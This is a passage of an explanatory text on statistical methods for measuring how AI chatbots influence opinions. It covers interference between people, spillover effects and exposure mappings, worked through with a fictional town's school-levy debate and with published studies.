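Suppose the bookkeeper's daughter-in-law would rate her opposition to the school levy at 62 out of 100 if she used ChatGPT and at 55 if she didn't. Statisticians call these two numbers her *potential outcomes*. The 7-point difference is ChatGPT's effect on her. Nobody can observe both numbers, because she either used ChatGPT or she didn't. But a researcher can estimate the average effect across many people by randomly choosing who uses ChatGPT and comparing the two groups, which will be alike on average in everything else.

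A person's outcome is *Y*(1) with AI and *Y*(0) without it. Treating *Y*(1) as a single number assumes that the daughter-in-law's opposition when she uses AI is 62 whether or not her husband, her neighbours and the editor of her newspaper also use it. In *Average treatment effects in the presence of unknown interference*, Sävje, Aronow and Hudgens (2017) trace this *no-interference assumption* to the statistician David Cox in 1958. An individual-exposure model is one that relies on it.

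Without the assumption, each person has many more potential outcomes. If the bookkeeper, her sister and her daughter-in-law can each use AI or not, there are eight combinations, and each woman could have a different opinion under each. With ten people there are 1,024 combinations, and with *n* people there are 2ⁿ.

The *stable unit treatment value assumption*, or SUTVA, requires both no interference and no hidden versions of the treatment with different effects. "Uses a chatbot" has many versions, from asking for a recipe once a month to discussing politics every evening. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, explains that a study which lumps versions together still estimates a definite quantity, the average of their effects weighted by how common each version is. "Doesn't use a chatbot" has versions too, since one non-user may read ten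 AI search summaries a day and another none.

Every route by which AI reaches non-users violates one half of SUTVA or the other. A reporter who drafts a story with AI changes what thousands of subscribers read. A colleague who has AI soften an email changes what the recipient reads. Speakers who pick up "delve" from ChatGPT may pass it on to friends. In the hospital experiment in Sichuan, patients' chatbot use changed what their physicians prescribed. All of these would be interference. AI search summaries differ because Google decides when to show them, regardless of who else uses a chatbot. They create a hidden version of non-use, because the researcher records the bookkeeper as untreated on a day when she read three of them.

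The hospital result is the strongest of these because the researchers assigned the chatbot at random. The chatbot's influence may have spread further than they could detect. Chen and colleagues mention that physicians could have influenced one another by talking, in which case the chatbot also indirectly influenced some of the comparison group.

### Direct, spillover, total and overall effects

Epidemiologists faced this problem long before AI, because a vaccine also protects people who don't get it. *Toward Causal Inference With Interference* (Hudgens and Halloran, 2008) defines four effects for such situations. They are easiest to see by comparing two towns, as *Designs for Vaccine Studies* (Halloran, 2024) does.

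Imagine half the people in town A get a vaccine and nobody in town B does. The towns are otherwise alike, and people from one never infect people from the other. In town A, 1% of vaccinated people and 4% of unvaccinated people fall ill, or 2.5% of the town. In town B, 10% fall ill.

| Effect | Comparison | Reduction in illness |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Vaccinated and unvaccinated people in town A | 3 points |
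| Spillover | Unvaccinated people in towns A and B | 6 points |
| Total | Vaccinated people in town A and unvaccinated people in town B | 9 points |
| Overall | Everyone in town A and everyone in town B | 7.5 points |

Hudgens and Halloran call the spillover effect the "indirect effect". The total effect is the sum of the direct and spillover effects, and it applies to someone who gets the vaccine in a town where others get it too. The overall effect is an average over everybody, so it includes the full spillover effect but only half the direct effect, because only half the people got the vaccine. That gives 6 + 0.5 × 3 = 7.5 points. Someone who studied only town A would find the direct effect of 3 points, multiply it by one half, and estimate the vaccine's overall effect at 1.5 points instead of 7.5.

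Something like this happened with cholera in Matlab, Bangladesh. Between 1985 and 1988, researchers randomly assigned women and children to one of two vaccines or a placebo. Halloran describes a later analysis that divided the 121,982 eligible people into 700 neighbourhoods, where vaccine coverage mostly ranged from 20% to 80%. The direct effect generally shrank as coverage rose, and was no longer statistically significant at high coverage. The spillover and overall effects grew with the difference in coverage between neighbourhoods. An official who compared only vaccinated people with their unvaccinated neighbours could have concluded that the vaccine did not work in the places where it prevented the most cholera.

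### A worked example with AI

The same arithmetic applies to opinions. Suppose that AI shifts attitudes to the levy by the following number of points on a 100-point scale:

shift = 4 × own use + 10 × share of AI users around the person

Own use is 1 for a user and 0 for a non-user. The share of AI users around someone is a simple *exposure mapping*, a rule that reduces everybody's AI use to one number for each person. In both columns below, 49% of people use AI, as in Pew's survey of US adults. In the first column, everyone has the same share of users around them. In the second, users mix more with other users, and non-users mix more with other non-users.

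| | Same surroundings | Clustered |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI users around users | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Share of AI users around non-users | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| Users' shift | 8.9 | 10.0 |
| Non-users' shift | 4.9 | 3.8 |
| Gap between users and non-users | 4.0 | 6.2 |
| Population shift according to the individual model | 1.96 | 3.04 |
| True population shift | 6.86 | 6.84 |

When users and non-users have the same surroundings, the 4-point gap between them is exactly the direct effect of using AI. The researcher errs by multiplying that gap by the 49% who use AI and reporting that AI has shifted the population by 1.96 points. This counts non-users as unaffected, when AI has moved them by 4.9 points. Following the same people over several years wouldn't help, because the researcher would subtract those 4.9 points as a background trend. Reweighting a survey to include the right share of non-users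 wouldn't help either, because the researcher would still count their shift as zero.

Clustering adds a second error. Of the 6.2-point gap, 4 points come from using AI and 2.2 from having more AI users around, so the gap is now too large for the direct effect. It is still too small for the population, where it implies a shift of 3.04 points instead of 6.84. (The true shift differs slightly between the columns because the shares are rounded.)

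A randomized trial would remove the 2.2 points and correctly estimate the direct effect at 4. But using the trial to calculate the population shift would again give 1.96, which is further from the truth than the flawed survey's estimate, because the trial's non-users still live in a town where AI is widely used.

The gap gives the right population figure only if users are surrounded entirely by other users, and non-users by other non-users. Users then shift 14 points and non-users none, so the population shifts 0.49 × 14 = 6.86 points. Such groups would in effect be separate communities, which is why cluster trials assign whole schools or towns to a treatment.

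How much this matters depends on the size of the spillover, and the 10 used for it in the formula is invented. In this example, the individual model captures 4/14 of the true shift, or 29%. If the spillover term were 0.4 instead, the model would capture 91%, and the omission would matter little. Nobody has measured the spillover for political opinions. It could be large even if each conversation has very little effect, because one person may talk to many AI users. But hearing the same argument for the twentieth time probably has less effect than hearing it for the first.

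### Small trials and society-wide change

Felton makes a closely related argument about social media and teenagers. The mental health of US teenagers has worsened since 2012, and some researchers blame the mass adoption of smartphones and social media. Critics reply that when people in trials quit social media, their mental health improves only slightly.

Felton replies that these trials test something different from the claim about teenagers, which concerns joining social media along with nearly everyone they know and using it for years. Trial participants quit after years of use, usually for one to three weeks, while everyone around them keeps using it.

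Felton isolates the last of these differences by imagining two trials in the same set of schools. In the first, the researchers pick one social media user from each school and randomly assign some of those students to quit. In the second, they assign every student in half of the schools to quit. One student, Alice, quits in both. In the first trial, her friends still show her posts, and any anxiety they get from social media may spread to her. If they mostly socialize online, she may also end up lonelier than before. News outlets keep publishing the kind of negative stories that spread well on social media. Quitting alone could therefore do Alice little good, or even harm her, although she would benefit if the whole school quit. Felton compares her to the only person who quits smoking in a badly ventilated building full of smokers.

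Applied to AI use, the two effects on a person are:

small-scale effect = *Y*(only she uses AI) − *Y*(nobody uses AI)

society-wide effect = *Y*(everybody uses AI) − *Y*(nobody uses AI)

In the worked example, the first is 4 points and the second is 14.

There is evidence that the direct effect of exposure can be much smaller than the total effect. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Facebook let US users announce that they had voted and see how many others had. The message produced about 60,000 extra votes among the people who saw it and another 280,000 among their friends. Counting only the direct effect would have missed more than four-fifths of the extra votes.

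Felton's argument shows that small effects in trials are compatible with large effects on society, but Felton says this isn't an endorsement of the case against social media. The argument likewise isn't evidence that AI has transformed public opinion, because it is equally compatible with AI having had almost no effect.

### Interference inside and outside a trial

Felton points out that whether interference ruins a trial of this kind depends on where the interference comes from. If researchers recruit one student from each of 500 schools, the participants never meet and can't affect one another, but their classmates outside the trial still affect them. The trial then correctly estimates what quitting does to one student in a school where others carry on, but not what would happen if everyone quit.

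If a study recruits 500 students from one university, many of them will know each other. The same is true in a workplace trial of AI, where an employee with access might share the model's templates with colleagues who don't have access. If those colleagues gain more from the templates than people who already have AI, the measured difference between the two groups shrinks. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists such spillovers within teams and classes among the main threats to AI trials, along with participants who secretly use AI.

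Treating some participants can affect others even if they don't know each other. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment on a platform whose software learns from all users' behavior. If the treated users watch certain videos more, the software may recommend those videos to the untreated users too, which makes the two groups more alike.

Sävje, Aronow and Hudgens showed that, if interference between participants isn't too widespread, an ordinary trial still estimates the average effect of changing one participant's own treatment, given the trial's mix of treated and untreated people. This estimate is a kind of direct effect, but it may be hard to apply to a setting with a different mix. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), people negotiated with one another, some with an AI that could act for them, and each player's access to AI changed which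 deals were available to the others. The researchers acknowledge that one of their main estimates mixes the effect of a player's own AI with the effects of other players' AI.

A trial can look for spillovers by comparing participants whose colleagues have different amounts of access. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) did this with Microsoft's Copilot assistant and found no significant difference between workers with many Copilot users among their close colleagues and workers with few. This is weak evidence against spillovers, because even in the "high saturation" teams only 37% of colleagues had access on average. The average worker had seven close colleagues, and many workers in these teams had just one colleague with Copilot, so their surroundings can't have differed much from those of the other group.

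### Why barring people from AI doesn't create an AI-free world

A researcher who wants to know what the levy debate would look like without AI might pay some people to stop using it, but the first difficulty is finding people who will agree. METR (2026), an organization that tests AI systems, had this problem when it measured how much AI speeds up experienced software developers. The developers submitted tasks, and METR randomly decided for each one whether they could use AI. A growing share of developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they didn't submit some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI.

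Developers who had also taken part in an earlier study took about 18% less time on tasks with AI, with a margin of error from 38% less to 9% more. METR thinks the true gain is probably larger, because the people and tasks that would have benefited most were missing from the data, which it calls an unreliable guide.

Following their instructions perfectly would not have removed AI from these developers' work. By early 2026, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code was writing about 4% of all code changes on GitHub, which hosts most open-source projects. A developer who wrote every line by hand could still have been building on code that AI wrote for someone else.

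The daughter-in-law would be in the same position if she joined a trial and gave up ChatGPT. She could install a browser extension that hides AI summaries, like the one Agarwal and Sen used, but that wouldn't change her newspaper or her colleagues. In the worked example, giving up AI moves a user from 8.9 points to 4.9. No participant in the trial reaches zero, the level in a town without AI.

She would also remember what she had learned. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give the example of a language app. Long-time users who stop for a week will still speak the language, but that doesn't mean the app taught them nothing. An effect that doesn't reverse when its cause goes away is called *hysteresis*. After a week without ChatGPT, the daughter-in-law would still know her two reasons for opposing the levy, so she would look much like a user and the trial would find almost no effect.

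### Whether interference always hides effects

In most of these examples, the individual model underestimates AI's influence. Bak-Coleman and colleagues expect social media trials in general to underestimate influence too. *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (2025) suggests the same problem in measuring researchers' productivity. It compares academics who began writing with AI to academics who didn't, some of whom were linked to AI users through joint papers. When the study left out comparison authors who had links to future AI users before those users took it up, AI appeared to raise productivity by about 20% in 2023 and 81% in 2025. When it left out everyone who was linked to an AI user at any time, the figures rose to 25% and 88%.

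We would expect this if co-authors share the benefits, because sharing narrows the gap. But dropping well-connected academics also changes the comparison, since those who remain may publish less for reasons unrelated to AI. According to the study, the check doesn't measure how large any spillover is.

Interference can also make an effect look too large, as it did with job applications on Freelancer.com. In April 2023, the website gave workers on its more expensive plans a button that wrote a cover letter tailored to the job. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) compared how workers with and without the button fared before and after its launch. Access raised a worker's chance of hearing back from an employer by 5.2%. Workers with access sent 85% of all applications, so the individual model would predict about 4% more replies across the site. Cui and colleagues found no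 sign that employers interviewed or hired more people in total.

An employer with one job to fill hires one person, however good the letters are, so one applicant's gain is largely another's loss. The tool also made a good letter less helpful to applicants, including those who didn't use it. Before it arrived, employers favoured workers whose letters closely matched the job. Afterwards, the correlation between a well-matched letter and a reply fell by 52%, and it fell even for letters written without the tool. Some of those letters may have been written with ChatGPT, which the site's records don't show.

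Neither half of the comparison is certain. The 5.2% gain doesn't hold up in all of the researchers' checks, and failing to find a change in total hiring doesn't prove there was none. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025), a study of the same site, supports the idea that good writers lose out. It uses data from before chatbots to simulate a market in which employers can no longer learn anything from cover letters. In the simulation, the most able fifth of workers were hired 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. The simulated loss falls on able workers whether or not they use AI, so comparing users with non-users wouldn't reveal it.

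Negative spillovers could affect opinions too. If people got tired of AI-written campaign messages against the levy, the messages might push them towards supporting it. In the table, the direct effect stays at 4 points, everyone has the same surroundings, and only the spillover changes.

| Spillover term | Users' shift | Non-users' shift | Gap | Population shift, individual model | True population shift |
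|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 × share | 8.90 | 4.90 | 4 | 1.96 | 6.86 |
| None | 4.00 | 0 | 4 | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| −2 × share | 3.02 | −0.98 | 4 | 1.96 | 0.98 |
| −4 × share | 2.04 | −1.96 | 4 | 1.96 | 0 |
| −10 × share | −0.90 | −4.90 | 4 | 1.96 | −2.94 |

With a spillover of −2, the individual model's estimate is twice the true shift. With −4, which resembles the job market, it estimates a shift when there was none. With −10, it estimates that opposition to the levy rose by 2 points when opposition fell by nearly 3.

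The gap is 4 points in every row. A larger sample would measure that gap more precisely, but it wouldn't help the researcher work out which row describes her town. For that, she would need to compare people whose surroundings differ, or study another town with less AI.

### When the individual model is enough

If the bookkeeper is deciding whether to start using ChatGPT herself, she needs to know only what it would do to her in the town as it is, because her choice won't change how many of her neighbours use it or how her newspaper is written. In the worked example that effect is 4 points, and an ordinary randomized trial measures it correctly. Felton says the same of a person thinking of quitting social media, or a parent deciding whether to let one child join. A government that wants to give every school pupil a chatbot has a different problem, because its decision changes everyone's surroundings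 at once.

The individual model also suits experiments that measure only a tool's effect on its user. In the autocomplete experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, both groups had similar background exposure to AI text and each participant wrote alone, so the half-point difference between the groups is a sound estimate of what the tool added.

Even a direct effect can change as AI spreads, just as the cholera vaccine's direct effect changed when more people were vaccinated. If half of the bookkeeper's friends already repeat ChatGPT's arguments about the levy, she may hear little new from ChatGPT itself. A trial from 2023, when fewer people used chatbots, could then overstate ChatGPT's effect on her now. To judge whether the result still applied, she would need to know how many of the participants' friends used AI at the time.

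## Measuring exposure through contacts and media

Two non-users in the same town can differ greatly in how much they are exposed to AI. One may live with a heavy ChatGPT user and read a local paper full of AI-generated text, while the other talks mostly to fellow non-users and reads old novels. To estimate a spillover effect, a researcher needs to compare non-users with one another, and measuring their exposure makes that possible.

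The rule that produces the number is called an exposure mapping. *Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference* (Aronow and Samii, 2013) defines it for any experiment as a function of the list of who gets which treatment and the traits that determine how other people's treatment reaches a given person, such as who her contacts are. For AI, the list records who uses it.

Manski (2013), in *Identification of treatment response with social interactions*, treats the individual-exposure model as one extreme. At the other extreme, anyone's treatment can affect anyone else in any way. Every change in who uses AI would then give each person a new exposure, and researchers could never find a group of people with the same exposure to average over. They have to choose a model between these extremes, based on what they know about how influence spreads.

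A mapping is correct if a person's outcome stays the same whenever her exposure does. Suppose the mapping describes the bookkeeper's exposure as "one of three contacts uses AI". It is correct only if her opinion of the school levy would be the same whether that contact is her daughter-in-law or someone she knows from church. Almost no simple mapping will be exactly correct.

### Four ways to count contacts

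In the formulas below, *z* is 1 for a contact who uses AI and 0 for one who doesn't, and *w* is the weight the researcher gives that contact.

- Share of contacts = sum of *z* / number of contacts
- Weighted share = sum of (*w* × *z*) / sum of *w*
- Threshold = 1 if the sum of *z* is at least *k*, and 0 otherwise
- Contacts of contacts = share of AI users among the people two steps away

The weights can be hours of conversation or a rating of how much the person trusts each contact. A threshold makes sense if people ignore an argument until they hear it from several people. Counting contacts of contacts accounts for arguments that people hear third-hand, as the bookkeeper's sister heard the levy argument.

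These formulas can rank the same people differently, as in this small network of three non-users:

| Non-user | Contacts, with hours of conversation a week |
|---|---|
| Bookkeeper | Daughter-in-law, an AI user (6); sister (2); friend from church (1) |
| Sister | Husband (8); bookkeeper (2) |
| Neighbour | Mother (8); two teachers, both AI users (1 each) |

The teachers also play cards with the sister's husband, and there are no other links.

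| Exposure | Bookkeeper | Sister | Neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of contacts | 1/3 = 0.33 | 0/2 = 0 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| Share weighted by hours | 6/9 = 0.67 | 0/10 = 0 | 2/10 = 0.20 |
| At least two users | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Contacts of contacts | 0/1 = 0 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 0/1 = 0 |

The neighbour is the most exposed if every contact counts equally, but the bookkeeper overtakes her if contacts are weighted by hours, because the neighbour spends most of her time with her mother. The sister knows no AI users, but she comes first in the bottom row because three of the four people two steps away from her (the daughter-in-law and both teachers) use AI.

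Since nobody has established which formula best predicts changes in opinion, a researcher should choose one before she sees the results. Otherwise she could try all four and report whichever shows an effect.

### Contact shares at Microsoft

Company records can show what share of a person's contacts actually use AI. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied how the coding agent Copilot CLI spread among Microsoft's engineers between January and April 2026. For each engineer in each week, they calculated what share of colleagues had used the tool in the previous 14 days. They calculated this separately for the people with whom the engineer regularly exchanged code reviews and for everyone under the same manager's manager. They also recorded whether the engineer's own manager had used it.

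| Colleagues who used the tool | Change in odds of trying it | Change in odds of continuing |
|---|---|---|
| More than 25% of people under the same manager's manager | +216% | +66% |
| The engineer's own manager | +82% | +22% |
| At least 25% of code reviewers | +54% | Similar to the rise in trying it |

The comparison in each row is with engineers who had no users in that group of colleagues.

All three associations are in the same direction, but one is four times as large as another. The largest is between people who may rarely talk to each other. Their shared manager may have encouraged everyone to try the tool, in which case the colleagues' use didn't cause the engineer's. Murphy-Hill and colleagues adjusted for the week and the engineer's broad division, but this wouldn't remove the effect of one manager's encouragement. They also measured whether engineers took up AI themselves, so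 the study doesn't show how AI influences people who remain non-users.

### Exposure through reading

The same approach works for links between people and the things they read:

reading exposure = sum over sources of (share of reading time × share of the source's text that AI wrote)

Here is the calculation for an imaginary reader, using the rates that AI detectors found for American newspapers and for web pages dated after ChatGPT's release:

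| Source | Share of reading time | Share with AI text | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspapers | 20% | 9% | 0.018 |
| Recent web pages | 50% | 35% | 0.175 |
| Older books | 30% | 0% | 0 |
| Total | 100% | | 0.193 |

She spends about 19% of her reading time on texts that AI wrote or substantially edited. The share of words that AI wrote is lower, because detectors also flag texts that people partly wrote.

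Nine-tenths of the total comes from web pages, so the result depends heavily on the 35% rate used for them. If she also reads older pages, the 10% rate that Pew found for all web pages may fit her better, which would lower her exposure to 0.068. AI search summaries count as a source with a rate of 100%. If she spent 5% of her time on them instead of on books, her exposure would rise from 0.193 to 0.243.

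A study of opinions should count only texts on the subject being studied. Some newspaper chains use AI for most of their weather stories, and a person who reads many of these would have a high exposure score unrelated to her view of the levy.

Reading exposure and contact exposure are better kept separate than added together, because nobody knows how many AI-written articles equal one conversation with a ChatGPT user. The two also interact, since a non-user who reads a lot of AI text can repeat it to her friends, even though she counts as zero in their contact shares.

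### A different kind of exposure

*Exposure* can also mean how useful AI could be to someone. In *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026) calculated this for US households from their web browsing in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. They used a language model to list five main activities for each website and rate whether ChatGPT could do or help with each one. A household's exposure is the share of its browsing time spent on sites where ChatGPT could do or help with at least four of the five.

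The formula and the one for reading exposure both multiply time shares by a score for each source, but their results can be very different. Time on Wikipedia counts in full because ChatGPT can help with all five of its activities, although people wrote nearly all of Wikipedia in 2021. Time on Facebook counts as zero, however many AI-written posts now appear there. Google scores three out of five, so the 14% of browsing time that households spent on it also counts as zero, even though many non-users now read AI summaries there.

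It works as a measure of potential usefulness. Households that scored one standard deviation higher were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have used ChatGPT by December 2024, when about 16% of all households had. A researcher could turn it into a measure of indirect exposure by updating the time shares and replacing the usefulness scores with rates of AI text.

### Collecting the data

A survey can ask people to name the five people they talk to most, how often they talk, and which of the five use chatbots. Answers to the last question are the least reliable. In email experiments by Zhu and Molnar, people seemed to underestimate how many of their friends write with AI. If everyone misses the same fraction of the users around them, the reported shares are too low, which makes each user seem more influential than they are. If people guess, their random errors pull the estimated effect towards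 zero. Researchers can interview the contacts too, but Blank and colleagues point out that people may under-report their own AI use because they think others disapprove of it.

To measure media exposure, a survey should ask which sources people read and for how long, because readers can't reliably report how much AI text they have seen. *UNEXPECTEDPARROTS* (Hazra, Clark and colleagues, 2026) tested a question about seeing AI text on simulated respondents played by a language model. One who knew little about AI answered "rarely" because she doubted she would recognise it, while one who knew a lot answered "often" because she expected to spot it.

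Browsing records avoid these problems of memory and recognition, but some people won't share them. Pew Research Center's *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online* started with 1,254 members of a browsing panel who had answered a survey in November 2023. By March 2025, 1,102 were still in the panel. Of these, 992 agreed to share their individual records, and 900 went online at least once that month. If the people who dropped out care more about privacy, they may be more likely to avoid chatbots, so the records could miss people who belong in a study of non-users.

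Pew Research Center found that about six in ten of the remaining 900 visited a search page with an AI summary that month. The records show that the page loaded, but not whether anyone read the summary. Blank and colleagues had browsing data only from home computers, so they missed everything people read on phones. In their sample, 14% of household heads were 65 or over, compared with 25% in US households that use the internet. Their weighting corrected the age balance but couldn't recover what people read on other devices.

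The researcher then has to save the pages people read before the websites change, and run an AI detector on them. Across thousands of pages, she can correct for the detector's false alarms and misses, but one person's score remains uncertain. Suppose someone reads 50 articles in a month, 10 of them written by AI. A detector that catches 72% of AI text and wrongly flags 1% of human text will usually flag between 5 and 10 of the 50. After correction, that person's estimated exposure could be anywhere from 13% to 27%, although the true figure is 20%.

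### Similar people become friends

Even perfect exposure data wouldn't show that exposure changed anyone's mind. Suppose shop owners mostly befriend other business people, who often use AI at work. Among shop owners who don't use AI, 60% of friends use it, compared with 30% for other non-users. These shop owners also oppose a proposed levy more strongly, because it would raise the tax on their shops. Their average opposition is 60 on a 100-point scale, compared with 50 for other non-users. A researcher who didn't know people's occupations would find that non-users with more AI-using friends oppose the levy more, even if no friend had influenced anyone.

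The tendency of similar people to form ties is called *homophily*. Shalizi and Thomas (2010) proved in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* that if an unmeasured trait affects both who befriends whom and what people do, then data on friends' behavior alone can't separate influence from similarity. A friend's past opinion is a clue to her traits, her traits are a clue to yours because you are friends, and your traits help predict your opinion. Her past opinion can therefore help predict yours even if she never influenced you, and even after accounting for your own past opinion.

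Without an experiment, the best remedy is to measure the traits responsible. According to Shalizi and Thomas, it's enough to measure either all the traits that affect the outcome or all those that affect friendship, but it's hard to be sure that none is missing. They discuss an earlier study of an instant-messaging network that matched people on 46 characteristics and could still have missed one that mattered.

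Another method compares a friend's apparent influence with that of an equally similar person who could not have had any. In a study of AI, the comparison group could be friends who started using it only after the survey. If people's opposition to the levy is linked as closely to how many of their friends later became users as to how many already were, similarity between friends probably explains the link. The comparison fails if early and late users attract different kinds of friends.

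### People influence one another at the same time

The bookkeeper and her friends affect each other's opinions of the levy. Manski (1991), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, calls the resulting difficulty the *reflection problem*. A group's average behavior may shape how its members behave, but it also reflects how they behave, because it is their average.

The formula for AI's effect on the levy debate, 4 × own use + 10 × share of AI users, hides this problem. The 10 could come from users repeating what ChatGPT told them, or from everyone being drawn towards the general opinion, whatever its source. With both possibilities, the formula becomes:

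shift = 4 × own use + *d* × share of AI users + *b* × average shift in the group

If half the group uses AI, very different values of *d* and *b* give identical results:

| Influence of AI users (*d*) | Pull of the group's average (*b*) | Non-users' shift | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 5 | 7 |
| 0 | 0.71 | 5 | 7 |

The rows also agree for any other share of users, so more data of the same kind wouldn't help.

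The researcher can predict what happens when more people use AI without knowing which row is right. She can define exposure by friends' AI use instead of their opinions, and estimate a single effect that includes both kinds of influence. Aronow and Samii note that exposure mappings generally don't distinguish between these channels. The difference matters to someone who wants to counter a false claim from a chatbot. If the bottom row is right, a correction that convinces a few people would spread to others even if none of them use AI. If the top row is right, it would stop with the people it convinced.

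### Trials that encourage contacts to use AI

An experiment can account for both similarity between friends and mutual influence. Researchers can encourage a random selection of people's friends to use ChatGPT, even though they can't require it. *Estimating peer effects in networks with peer encouragement designs* (Eckles, Kizilcec and Bakshy, 2016) describes a trial of this kind on Facebook. The researchers randomly varied how users' posts appeared to friends, for example by showing some with an open comment box that made replying easier. Users who got more feedback as a result posted more and gave more feedback to others. When the researchers estimated the same effects without using the random assignment, some estimates were too high and others too low.

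For AI, researchers could recruit non-users along with their contacts, then offer the contacts of a random half of the non-users help using a chatbot to read about the levy. Suppose the offer raises the share of AI users among a non-user's contacts by 10 percentage points, and the non-users' opposition rises by one point. The estimated effect of going from none of a non-user's contacts using AI to all of them using it is then 1 / 0.10 = 10 points. The chatbot link that patients received in the Sichuan hospital experiment was this kind of encouragement.

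The calculation assumes that the offer affects the non-user only through her contacts' AI use. An offer about the levy might break this assumption by getting people to talk about the levy more, whether or not they use a chatbot. Researchers could guard against that by giving the other half's contacts an ordinary article about the levy. Eckles and colleagues recommend an encouragement that people hardly notice.

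They also recommend encouraging a person's behavior towards particular contacts where possible. For example, an email program could offer its AI drafting button only for messages to randomly chosen recipients, so the same sender would write to some people with AI and to others without it. In simulations, this kind of design reduced the uncertainty of the estimates by 20% to more than 90%.

A trial would still have to be large. If opinions have a standard deviation of 20 points, detecting a one-point shift with 80% probability takes about 6,300 non-users in each group. The result would apply to contacts who start using AI when encouraged to. *Peer Encouragement Designs in Causal Inference with Partial Interference* calls such effects "local". If people who refuse the offer did use AI, they might pass on what they learned in a different way.

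Random assignment doesn't give everyone the same chance of exposure either, as *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (2020) stresses. If each contact has a 50% chance of using AI, the bookkeeper has a 50% chance that at least two of her three contacts will, but her sister, who has only two contacts, has a 25% chance. Without a correction, people with many contacts would be overrepresented in the exposed group. Aronow and Samii correct for this by weighting each person by one divided by her chance of the exposure she received, so an exposed bookkeeper counts as two people and an exposed sister as four. Someone with only one contact can't have two who use AI, so she has to be left out.

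### Contacts the researcher doesn't know about

Randomization doesn't show who talks to whom. A survey that asks people to name five contacts can miss casual ones, such as a hairdresser who uses ChatGPT and has strong views on a tax.

Suppose a survey records half of each person's contacts. Among people with no recorded AI users, 30% of the unrecorded contacts use AI, so the true share is 15%. Among people whose recorded contacts all use AI, 50% of the unrecorded contacts do too, so the true share is 75%. If an outcome changes steadily by 10 points as the share goes from 0% to 100%, the two groups differ by 6 points. A researcher who sees only the recorded contacts thinks she is comparing 0% with 100%, so she reports an effect of 6 points instead of 10.

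Phone and messaging records can fill some of the gaps, although they miss face-to-face conversation. *Estimating the total treatment effect in randomized experiments with unknown network structure* (Yu, Airoldi and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that doesn't require knowing who is friends with whom, but assumes that the influences on a person add up. Under that assumption, giving AI to a random tenth of a town where nobody has it should shift average opinion a tenth as much as giving it to everyone would. A researcher who finds a shift of 1.4 points can multiply it by ten to estimate a shift of 14 points if everyone had AI. This also multiplies the margin of error by ten, and the estimate is wrong if people change their minds only after hearing an argument from several friends.

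### What an estimate means if the mapping is wrong

Measuring exposure as the share of contacts who use AI gives every contact equal weight, though some surely have more influence than others. Suppose the bookkeeper's opposition is 50 points if none of her three contacts uses AI, 58 if only her daughter-in-law does, 52 if only her sister does, and still 50 if only her friend from church does. Her exposure is one-third in each of the last three cases, but her opposition is different in each.

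Sävje (2021) argues in *Causal inference with misspecified exposure mappings* that researchers can still use such a mapping if they interpret the result as an average. If each contact is equally likely to be the one who uses AI, the bookkeeper's expected opposition at an exposure of one-third is 53.3, which is 3.3 points from its value at no exposure. No single contact has that average effect, and it would change if AI use became more common among daughters-in-law than among churchgoers.

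Sävje proved that large experiments can estimate this average accurately even if the mapping is badly wrong, as long as the errors for different people aren't closely related. If one person forgets to mention her hairdresser and another her cousin, their errors largely cancel out.

In *Exposure effects are not automatically useful for policymaking*, Auerbach, Auerbach and Tabord-Meehan (2024) accept the proof but doubt that the average is very useful. They give the example of a police department that assigns extra officers to random city blocks. If criminals move to other blocks, and the researchers are wrong about which ones, the estimated spillover can have almost any size and even the wrong sign. The same could happen with AI if people adopted arguments from AI-using relatives but reacted against those from AI-using colleagues. A survey that recorded mostly relatives would find that AI's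 arguments spread through conversation, even if the reaction against colleagues was stronger overall.

They allow two exceptions. An estimate clearly different from zero is evidence that some spillover exists, and if all the spillovers have the same sign, the estimate will have that sign too. So a randomized trial with a crude contact share could show that AI's influence reaches non-users. It couldn't measure how far a whole town would shift if everyone used AI, unless the share closely matched how influence works.

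### When everyone hears the same models

The share of a person's contacts who use AI measures exposure worst when a few AI models reach nearly everyone, because comparisons among non-users, like those between users and non-users, miss influence that everyone shares. Suppose AI users make up 20% of one non-user's contacts and 60% of another's, and conversation shifts a non-user in proportion to that share, up to 10 points if all her contacts use AI. Conversation then shifts the two by 2 and 6 points. If both also read search summaries and news articles that draw on the same models, and this reading shifts each of them by another 5 points, their total shifts are 7 and 11 points. The difference is still 4 points, so comparing them does not reveal the 5 points from media.

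Measuring exposure through reading has the same weakness if everyone reads similar amounts of AI text. The shared source also violates Sävje's condition, because an exposure mapping that omits it is wrong for everyone in the same way. More recent methods don't solve this problem. *Design-based Estimation and Inference on Quantile Exposure Effect under General Interference* (2026) assumes that a person's exposure depends only on treatments and ties in their own part of the network, and describes this assumption as standard.

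Random assignment may not help either. In an earlier version of *Identification of treatment response with social interactions*, Manski (2010) found that random assignment generally reveals nothing about the effects of treatment when some people are "leaders" who may affect outcomes throughout the population. A model that writes summaries for millions of people resembles such a leader.

Conversation can also look unimportant when people have already seen the same material elsewhere. If the bookkeeper has read both arguments against the levy in a search summary, she learns little from hearing them from her daughter-in-law.

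The nine models that Tsirtsis and colleagues tested mostly shifted people's posts in the same directions, so a researcher would learn little by comparing people whose contacts use different models. To detect the influence of a source that everyone shares, she would have to find places or periods where the source was different.

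## Measuring exposure for whole communities

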